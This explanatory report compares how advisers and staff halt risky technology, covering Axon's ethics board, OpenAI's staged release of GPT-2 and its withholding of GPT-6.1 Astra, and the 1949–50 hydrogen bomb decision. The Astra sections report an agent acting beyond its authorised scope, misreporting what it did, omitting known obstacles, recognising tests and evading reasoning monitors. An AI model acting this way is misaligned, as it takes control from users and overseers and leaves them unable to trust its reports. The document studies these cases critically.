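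Waiting also cost each company little. Axon stopped the school drone three days after announcing that development had begun, so it had almost nothing to write off. OpenAI gave up some possible growth in a product that its investors did not value much. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if advisers opposed a company's most important product. OpenAI did withhold a major model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, but the company made that decision itself.

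### Should a company's advisers be able to stop it?

One argument for keeping boards advisory is that anyone who can block a product should be accountable to the company's customers. A company can be sued over its products, and its directors can lose their jobs. Outside experts who meet a few times a year face neither risk.

Experts also know more about some parts of a decision than others. OpenAI's council was well qualified to judge whether erotic chats might make people dependent on a chatbot, but it had no special authority on whether adults should be free to take that risk. Protecting minors is a stronger reason to stop the feature, because most people who would let adults decide for themselves still want to keep children from using it.

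A binding vote would have ended Axon's pilot, which could have shown which side was right. A third of those voting supported the pilot, and even the members who resigned acknowledged that the original drone might save a life. Companies might also show a board much less if it could stop them. Axon described the drone to its advisers when it was still a concept, and a company expecting a veto might have waited until it had a finished product and a signed customer.

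Advisory boards have also changed what companies do. Axon kept face recognition off its cameras for six years, which may have spared many people from being scanned. The board also persuaded Axon to support laws on licence plate readers and to set up a group for community representatives to comment on its products. Members would have achieved none of this if they had refused to serve without a veto.

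One argument against such boards is that the company chooses their members and questions, and decides when to announce a product and when a halt is over. Axon broke its commitment to consult its board when that became inconvenient, then replaced the board with a less independent one. The arrangement imposed no serious penalty for either step.

A company can also claim credit for advice it no longer follows. In the post announcing the Edmonton trial, Smith argued that Axon should be the one to explore face recognition because of its strong ethics governance and its "practice of pausing when appropriate". Axon had paused because its advisory board advised against the technology, and most of the board's members had since resigned in protest.

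Two people who worked with Axon's old board have concluded that oversight has to come from outside companies. Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project, told The Markup that relying on firms to create their own advisers was "a very problematic concept". Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the board, argued that ethics needs law as a backstop. They are probably right about armed drones and police surveillance, where the people at risk are not the company's customers and cannot protect themselves by buying something else. But laws take years to pass, and companies will keep asking for advice in the meantime.

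Advisory boards without a veto could be more effective if the company and its advisers wrote down in advance what would end a halt. In 2019, for example, Axon could have agreed to publish error rates for different skin colours, measured by an outside laboratory on real body-camera video, before any police force tried the system on the public. The company would still have made the decision, but outsiders could have checked it. Friedman asked for something similar in December 2025, but he had left the board more than three years earlier, and Axon had no obligation to show him the results.

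## AI models withheld by their own developers

Advisers can object to a product, but a company's executives usually decide whether to release it, and they often learn about its dangers from their own staff. In two well-known cases, OpenAI held back a major language model after employees raised concerns. It withheld GPT-2 in February 2019 because people might misuse it, and GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of how the model behaved in tests. No outside panel is known to have recommended either halt.

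### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence or two, the model could continue for several paragraphs in a similar style. The best-known sample was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which OpenAI got on the tenth try. In 2019, few people had seen a computer write so fluently.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. It released a small version of the model and a paper on how GPT-2 worked, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

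OpenAI then released larger versions over nine months, an approach it called staged release. In a staged release, a developer makes a model available in steps, by size or by group of users, and watches the effects of each step before taking the next. OpenAI measured size in parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Models with more parameters generally wrote more convincing text. Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues (2019) describe OpenAI's experience in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

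| Parameters | Public release | What OpenAI released or shared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February 2019 | A paper describing all four sizes |
| 355 million | May 2019 | Sample outputs for researchers working on detection; larger versions for selected partners |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 | A model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

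Four outside groups studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's articles, and 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained the model further on four kinds of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and found that it could then produce propaganda for each. The University of Oregon examined biases in the model's text, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect that text after the model had been trained further on a particular subject.

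These partners supplied evidence but had no vote on the release. OpenAI released the full version even though much of their evidence supported its original worry by showing that the model was persuasive and that extremists could adapt it.

OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 partly because the change from the 774-million version, which was already public, seemed small. In another Cornell survey, readers gave text from the 1.5-billion version an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. Most of the increase from 6.07 to 6.91 had therefore come with the release of the 774-million version in August. Comparing the two largest versions is fair, but a developer that always compares a model with its previous release can, after many small increases, release a model it would not have released in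 one step.

OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff and partners watched online forums and found people discussing malicious uses, but those people showed little understanding of the technology, and the discussions had declined by May. The lack of evidence was reassuring mainly about amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that well-funded groups, such as those working for governments, were more likely to be capable of misusing the model and were much harder to observe.

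The detection program correctly identified about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI said that it was not accurate enough to use alone. If it also mistook 5% of human writing for GPT-2's, and one post in a hundred on some website came from the model, then among 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 posts written by people. About five out of six flagged posts would be human writing.

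In October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, Harvard student Max Weiss tested the kind of misuse the company feared. He used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments received, and people Weiss surveyed could not reliably tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the government and withdrew them. Withholding the largest model had not prevented him from submitting the comments.

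### Two students and about $50,000

Other people could rebuild GPT-2 because OpenAI had published its design. On 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released a model as large as the one OpenAI was still withholding. They had recently earned master's degrees at Brown University and had no experience building language models. They collected web pages by following OpenAI's description of its data, adapted code from another research group, and used about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the tests they tried.

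An earlier attempt had ended differently. In June, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had copied the full model and would release it on 1 July. He argued that people needed to get used to machine-written text, and that hiding the model would only delay this. After talking with OpenAI's staff and others, he changed his mind and kept his copy private. (It also turned out to be considerably weaker than the original.)

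Leahy still did not think GPT-2 was very dangerous. In his essay *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he argued that somebody would one day build something that was, and that researchers should be in the habit of holding back by then. OpenAI could rely only on persuasion to stop others from releasing a model. It persuaded Leahy, a student, but two other students put a full-sized model on the internet ten weeks later.

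Gokaslan and Cohen reasoned that withholding a model helped little if two students could copy it, and that researchers needed such models to learn how to detect their output. Larger companies were also building comparable systems by then, and in September 2019 Salesforce released a language model slightly larger than GPT-2.

OpenAI's decision therefore delayed public access to a model of this size by about six months. The delay may have been useful because it gave four research groups time to look for problems, but it could not have lasted much longer. Computing has since become so cheap that in July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left the company, trained a model that matched the full GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672.

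Anyone with the paper, enough computing power and some patience could replicate the model, so the halt kept out only people without money or skill. OpenAI's own monitoring suggested that many would-be abusers were in that group, which is a better argument for the halt than its critics usually allowed. That argument does not apply to governments running propaganda campaigns, which could have trained their own copies.

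### Was it a stunt or a rehearsal?

Many researchers criticised OpenAI in February 2019 for withholding GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused the company of spreading fear and making its results impossible to reproduce. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University thought GPT-2 was a fairly ordinary advance and did not see what OpenAI could achieve by withholding work so close to that of other laboratories. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. People had learned to distrust doctored photographs because the tool for making them was widely available, and Zhang expected them to learn to distrust text in the same way.

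In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and it called its decision to withhold the model an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. The company wanted the field to start discussing when researchers should withhold results, before the results became more dangerous. It kept to its schedule in autumn 2019, after others had released larger models, partly to complete a full trial of staged release.

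If the aim was to set a norm, the replications do not prove that the experiment failed, since practice at withholding a model can be useful even when that model is not dangerous. But critics reasonably replied that if a company raises the alarm over a model that soon proves mostly harmless, fewer people may listen the next time. Journalists still summarise the episode, usually with some amusement, as the time OpenAI called a model too dangerous to release.

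In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a much larger model than GPT-2, only through its own servers, where it could monitor users and cut them off. This was a way to control misuse, but also how the company planned to make money, and it is unclear how much OpenAI would have restricted access without the revenue. Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but someone leaked it within about a week. Today many companies publish models far stronger than GPT-2 for anyone to download, and OpenAI resumed doing so in August 2025.

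Companies that keep a model on their own servers now usually release it in stages to different groups of users. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would soon release GPT-6 Astra, it planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic went further and offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations (Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

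### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an agent that could carry out long tasks by operating software for its user, early in September 2026. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the company planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it expected to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the new version.

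OpenAI's researchers had found that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of test. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said these covered whether the model stayed within the scope users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The two faults are worse together, because people rely on an agent's reports to notice when it has gone too far. An agent might open an account it had no permission to use, and if it also misreports what it did, the user may never find out.

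Jain said the version "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Training had made the model more persistent, which helps with difficult tasks, but a persistent agent may also try to get around a missing permission as it would any other obstacle. Kobie reported that Jain told journalists the company had to balance keeping the model within scope with avoiding "laziness", by which she meant giving up when a task gets difficult.

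It is harder to establish how bad GPT-6.1 Astra was. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as a clear improvement on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company reported in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions, such as making unapproved purchases. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been worse than GPT-6 Astra and still better than models that millions of people had used over the summer. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

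OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful that week. It had just admitted that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. Technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing an agent that was more likely to exceed its instructions would then have been hard to defend to regulators or customers. The safety concern may still have been sincere, since the incidents were good evidence of the danger. But because of the outside pressure, the case shows little about what OpenAI would do with similar test results at a less sensitive time.

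### Delayed or scrapped?

News organisations described the decision differently. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI was "delaying" the model. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the *New York Times* reported that the company had scrapped the release because the model did not meet its safety standards. The *Wall Street Journal* also described a cancellation.

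OpenAI's own words fit a cancellation better. Jain said the version had failed to meet the bar, and the company said it would not release that version publicly. It did not announce a new date or a condition for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. But Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short summary of the *Journal*'s report, adds that OpenAI planned to use the same base model for further research. A base model is the large network that a company builds first and then trains further to behave in particular ways, so OpenAI could discard the faulty behaviour and keep most of what it had paid for.

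It is therefore accurate to say that the version was scrapped, and reasonable to say that customers waiting for a better Astra faced a delay. The halt did not extend to the rest of the 6.1 series. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and later GPT-6.1 Terra, both meant to provide strong performance for less money, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (2026). OpenAI's safety report for Terra, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), came out on 26 October and included tests of whether the model respected warnings and avoided deceiving users.

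### Fifty days later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers got a new Astra between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned. On a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost (Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

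It is less clear whether OpenAI had fixed the faults. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has a section on "blocker deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses the report's main findings. On most tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers and users intend), GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, particularly on the kind of work agents do. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work.

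If those results are right, OpenAI had probably fixed much of the first problem. GPT-6.1 Astra had been worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authority, while GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with GPT-6 Astra on agents' tasks in general. Some of the second problem remained, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was still worse than GPT-6 Astra at one part of honest reporting. The lapse may have been much smaller than the one in September, and leaving out an obstacle is less serious than hiding an unauthorised action. But these findings compare GPT-6.2 Astra only with GPT-6 Astra, so nobody outside the company can tell how much had changed since the withheld version.

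The tests had also become less reliable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Mowshowitz, who already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned, argued that similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because such tests become more misleading as models improve. His argument is plausible, but it is unclear what score he would have considered good enough.

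OpenAI responded partly by strengthening the controls around the model. It said it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet" and improved its internal defences against unauthorised behaviour. This is sensible if nobody knows how to train the behaviour out completely, but it changes what "meeting the bar" means, because a model can then pass with a fault that the controls are supposed to contain.

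The model may also have become less useful. Keverenge reported that early testers complained that GPT-6.2 Astra got stuck in loops and declared tasks finished too soon. Stopping early is roughly what Jain had called laziness, so the complaints could be a side effect of making the model more cautious, though they could also be unrelated. OpenAI believed that some reviewers had missed its last-minute improvements.

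### Who could have said no

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the decision and may reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

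OpenAI's safety framework focuses on a few kinds of severe harm. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would stop checking models before release for their ability to manipulate people. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra on three remaining categories: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI development). The model reached the top level, "Critical", for cybersecurity and the next level down, "High", for the other two. OpenAI released it with added safeguards.

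Crossing a threshold thus led to more precautions rather than a halt, and the faults that did stop GPT-6.1 Astra were outside the three rated categories. The decision was somewhat similar to that of the safety board that recommended ending Merck's Vioxx trial without a formal stopping rule. In both cases, people judged the results unacceptable. Such judgement is valuable because no list of thresholds covers everything, but it depends heavily on who is judging and what else they want.

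The Associated Press traced the September decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers, and Jain explained it publicly. Neither account establishes who made the final decision. An employee's objection isn't binding under the framework, so someone in management must at least have agreed with it. But the researchers had an advantage over most outside advisers because they ran the tests. An executive who overruled them would have known that many colleagues had seen the same results.

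OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than any employee, and is one of the few panels at a technology company whose advice to stop would be binding. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Sam Altman, the chief executive, among its members. That September the company removed him from the committee, made it an independent body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, and gave it the power to delay releases. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers part of their agreements with the company. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release.

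No public record shows that the committee has ever used this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays until OpenAI took certain precautions, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality. Press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra do not attribute the decision to the committee. It may have been involved privately, or it may have influenced the outcome without acting, if executives expected it to object. Because its proceedings are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee intervenes privately or always agrees with the company.

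Confidentiality is partly justified, because a company will speak more openly about dangerous flaws to directors who keep the details private. But the committee could publish how many releases it had delayed, and for how long, without revealing those details.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also moved away from fixed limits. In 2023 it promised not to train or release more dangerous models until it had the safeguards its policy required, but it replaced that promise in February 2026. According to *TIME*, the company would now consider delaying development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition means that the company need not consider a delay when a rival is level with it. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 similarly lets the company relax its requirements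 if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

By late 2026, Anthropic was being stricter in practice than that policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic's pause covers all new frontier models, whereas OpenAI had stopped one version that failed its tests and released the next version seven weeks later.

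The condition is loose, because "improved" is vague and Anthropic will decide when the filters are good enough. A company could make such a promise firmer by publishing its target failure rate and letting an outside laboratory measure the actual rate. The pause is also recent, so there is no evidence yet of how Anthropic will behave if the pause becomes expensive.

### Beyond a voluntary process

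Outside experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, but several were uneasy about how the company had made it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process" and called for independent oversight. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem, and that developers needed evidence that the improvement held outside those tests. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra describes signs that the model recognised tests, which makes his warning look well founded.

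Baronchelli found it strange that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed. The comparison is good, but carmakers must also meet safety laws and face recalls when they do not. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set equivalent rules for AI. He thought that talk of slowing down had changed little, and that enforceable limits mattered more than the pace of development.

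The US government had already shown that it could remove a model from the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Both were available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system. However, an executive order that month had set up only a "voluntary framework" for showing models to the government before release and had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

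The framework is voluntary, but a forced withdrawal can make it harder for other developers to refuse the government's requests. OpenAI began the launch of GPT-5.6 with a limited preview for a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who was taking part. The company was formally free to refuse, but a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has a good reason to agree. Similarly, American biologists in 1977 accepted the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health partly because they feared what Congress might pass instead.

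Government power of this kind can compel developers to act, which company advisers cannot do, but it only partly meets Barez's request. He wanted a way for outsiders to determine how release decisions were made, and an order from the Commerce Department can be as hard to examine as a decision by a company's executives. The government's power also depends on how the developer distributes the model. Anthropic could withdraw its models because they ran on servers it controlled. OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 after November 2019, because by then anyone could have a copy of the full model.

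## A government overrules its advisers: the hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

In 2026 the US government had the power to make Anthropic withdraw its models. Nobody had similar power over the government in 1949, when it had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, an agency run by five commissioners, built the country's nuclear weapons. A 1946 law had given the commission a standing panel of scientists and engineers, the General Advisory Committee. Its chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

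Those bombs released energy by splitting heavy atoms, a process called fission. A hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, would fuse light atoms and might be a thousand times as powerful. Physicists had discussed the idea since 1942 but had done little work on it. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) cites the physicist Edward Teller, the bomb's most persistent advocate, who recalled that only three senior physicists had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for about 11 months in total.

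In September 1949 an American plane picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a hydrogen bomb effort on the scale of the wartime atomic project. Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, physicists at Berkeley, told Congress's atomic energy committee that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. The commission asked its advisers what to do, and eight of the nine met in Washington at the end of October.

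### What the committee recommended

None of the eight supported a high-priority programme to develop the Super, but the General Advisory Committee (1949) favoured a good deal of other weapons work in its report of 30 October. It wanted the commission to study how to produce more material for fission bombs and to step up work on bombs for battlefield use. It also strongly favoured the "booster", a fission bomb made more efficient by burning a little hydrogen fuel, if tests planned for 1951 went well. Research on fusion would therefore continue, and the halt would apply only to the Super.

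The members disagreed about how firm the halt should be. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment and wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build one. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by a country that cheated, even without inspections. Their proposal left the United States free to reconsider if the Soviet Union refused.

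The committee's technical objection was that only exploding a bomb could show whether a design worked. The bomb would also need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors would have to make. But the members gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem a better than even chance of success within five years, so technical doubt can't have been their main reason for objecting.

Their strategic argument was that the country could retaliate with atomic bombs even if the Soviet Union built a Super. Lee DuBridge, one of the six, compared the two weapons in December. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys only a hundred times the area (1,000^(2/3) = 100). DuBridge thought about thirty atomic bombs could do the same job as a Super against any realistic target. Each Super would use as much fission material as four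 atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take up reactor time that could have produced four more. A Super would therefore replace thirty atomic bombs but use the resources for eight. After accounting for the other resources it needed, he estimated that it would destroy only two or three times as much area for the same resources.

This argument depended on having plenty of atomic bombs. The United States had only 56 in 1948, according to a Carnegie Corporation summary (1995) of historian David Holloway's work on the Soviet bomb. By DuBridge's reckoning, that was worth fewer than two Supers. The stockpile was growing, though, and nobody expected a Soviet Super soon.

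The moral argument was that a weapon of this size could hardly be used without killing a vast number of civilians. The majority feared it might become "a weapon of genocide", and Fermi and Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light". Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee, asked Truman what distinguished one Super from the 143 fission bombs that could destroy the same 1,000 square miles. The question was fair, since the advisers had just recommended more fission bombs. The advisers' best answer was that an army could use a fission bomb against an airfield or massed troops, while almost the only target large enough for a Super was a city.

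The members never properly explained why they had accepted slow work on the Super since 1947 and now wanted to renounce it. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He later gave Conant much of the credit for changing his mind. Rabi and Fermi had also leaned towards going ahead on the Saturday of the meeting but were against it by Sunday. Galison and Bernstein think a rushed weekend was too short for such questions, which seems right.

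### How the decision reached Truman

The commission usually decided on new weapons itself, after consulting the Defense Department. In a memorandum to Truman (Lilienthal 1949, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*), the commissioners explained that this decision was too far-reaching for them to make alone. Chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the bomb at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and develop the bomb if that failed.

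The advisory committee had therefore persuaded most of the commissioners, but they had left the decision to Truman. They also warned him that McMahon's committee was preparing to act, so they might not have been able to keep the decision anyway.

All five commissioners accepted that the Soviet Union could probably build the bomb about as quickly as the United States, but they disagreed about what followed from this. Smyth doubted that the Super would bring much military advantage even if the Soviets had it, and pointed out that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. Dean feared that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a monopoly and shake the confidence of allies in western Europe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), in *The United States Military Position*, called sole Soviet possession "intolerable" and argued that American restraint would not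 stop other countries from developing it.

Oppenheimer had told Alvarez over lunch that the Soviets would build the bomb if the Americans did, but not otherwise. The committee's majority argued more cautiously that the United States would be safe whether or not the Soviets built it. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, talked with Oppenheimer but was not convinced. According to an associate, he asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

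Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, to advise him. Johnson favoured the bomb and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson's view mattered most. While they deliberated, opposition within the commission weakened. By late January Smyth was hinting that he might now support the project, and Pike said he did not know what his own views were.

On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal agreed reluctantly. Truman approved the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting and announced that the commission would "continue" its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The next day he learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. On 10 March, partly because of fears about what Fuchs had revealed, Truman secretly ordered preparations for production,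 although nobody yet knew how to make the bomb work.

### An adviser's power, and the secrecy order

The committee had a legal status that most company boards lack, but it could not block anything. It also could not use publicity the way Axon's advisers later did. After a senator mentioned the Super on television and the *Washington Post* reported it in November, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing the weapon in public. Senators could still call for the bomb, and so could Harold Urey, a Nobel prize-winning chemist who was not a government adviser.

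When Lilienthal told the committee of Truman's decision, he found the meeting "like a funeral party", especially when he said they were all gagged. Some members asked whether they should resign, and he urged them not to. Resigning would have had less effect than usual because the gag would have kept them from fully explaining their reasons.

Several opponents of the bomb believed an open debate might have changed the outcome. Polls only partly support this view. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73% backed the bomb and 18% opposed it, but about half wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March, 68% wanted to try for international control before going ahead, though over three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. A public debate would probably have helped Fermi and Rabi's conditional proposal more than the majority's outright renunciation. Galison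 and Bernstein consider Truman's decision almost inevitable, given his inclinations, his concern about Congress and his trust in Acheson.

Scientists could still refuse to do the work. The commissioners had warned Truman that an all-out programme would need the scientific community's support, and at first many leading physicists withheld it. Hans Bethe, wartime head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, refused to take part, and Richard Feynman declined an invitation to join. The laboratory's director complained that Oppenheimer was merely "neutral" when his encouragement would have helped recruit others. But such a refusal works only if nearly everyone joins it, and Teller and others were eager to proceed. After the Korean War began in June 1950, Bethe and other holdouts reluctantly agreed to consult.

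### A design that worked

The committee's technical doubts soon looked justified. In 1950, calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the fusion reaction in Teller's original design would die out. Dean, by then the commission's chairman, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might leave the country with 100 or 150 fewer fission bombs.

Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different approach. In the earlier designs, the fission bomb was meant to heat the hydrogen fuel until it ignited. In the Teller–Ulam design, X-rays carry the fission bomb's energy to the fuel and compress it to a very high density, which makes it much easier to burn. Oppenheimer supported the new approach and later called it "technically sweet".

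Most of the remaining opposition among the scientists faded, although the moral objection still applied to the new design. Bethe explained that a workable bomb meant a race with the Soviet Union, and that he wanted the United States to win it. In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer tried once more for a halt. It argued that the United States should postpone its first full test while an agreement to ban the bomb was still possible, but it found no support in Washington.

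| Date | Test | Explosive power | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1951 | George (US) | Not a full-scale hydrogen bomb | Showed that a fission explosion could start a fusion reaction |
| November 1952 | Mike (US) | 10 megatons | First test of the Teller–Ulam design, in a device the size of a house |
| November 1952 | King (US) | 0.5 megatons | Very large fission bomb, a fallback for the Super |
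| August 1953 | First Soviet fusion device | 0.4 megatons | Small enough for an aircraft, but limited in power |
| March 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry |
| November 1955 | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb | A few megatons | Probably used something like the Teller–Ulam design |

Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Response* explains that the 1953 Soviet device used alternating layers of uranium and hydrogen fuel, which limited how much fuel it could hold.

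Bravo confirmed one of the committee's warnings. The bomb was nearly twice as powerful as its designers had predicted, and its fallout killed one Japanese fisherman and made others ill. After protests around the world, President Eisenhower told his advisers that other countries would keep thinking "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" unless the United States sought a pause in testing. The defence secretary, the Joint Chiefs and Strauss objected, and Eisenhower dropped the idea.

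### The advice used against Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952, after supporters of the hydrogen bomb campaigned to stop Truman from reappointing him. In November 1953 William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, accused him of being a Soviet spy, partly because he had opposed the bomb. At a security hearing the following spring, a lawyer questioned him about the 1949 report. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes the exchange, in which Oppenheimer maintained that his opposition had not been "unqualified and permanent". The lawyer then read him the sentence in which the majority said the bomb should never be produced.

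All eight witnesses who testified against Oppenheimer had supported the bomb in 1949. Teller said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understood better". But five other early supporters testified for Oppenheimer, so people could disagree with his advice without doubting his loyalty. In June 1954 the commission, now under Strauss, declared him a security risk and withdrew his clearance. The case also involved his left-wing past, so it is hard to say how much his advice contributed to the decision. Scientists asked to advise the government afterwards could see that their confidential recommendations might be used as evidence against them.

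### Would waiting have been safe?

Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Truman could safely have followed the committee's advice. York assumed that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead regardless, while the United States kept improving its fission bombs and worked on the booster. In his scenario, the United States would have had a half-megaton fission bomb by late 1952, roughly a match for the Soviet device of August 1953. Detecting that device would have prompted an American crash programme, which would have had better computers and more knowledge of fusion than were available in 1950.

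York considered two ways the race might then have gone. In the worse case, the Soviet Union tested its true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as it actually did, and the United States tested one between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would have mattered little, because building a useful number of bombs takes years and the United States had more capacity to produce them. York thought it more likely that the Soviet test would have come years later, because Soviet scientists would not have had Mike as evidence that a much better design existed, or its fallout to analyse for clues.

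Later evidence about the Soviet programme makes that second case less certain. German Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb from 1952, wrote in *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996) that spying had helped the early theoretical work but that Soviet scientists had developed many important ideas on their own. They might therefore have reached the better design without an American example, though not necessarily by 1955.

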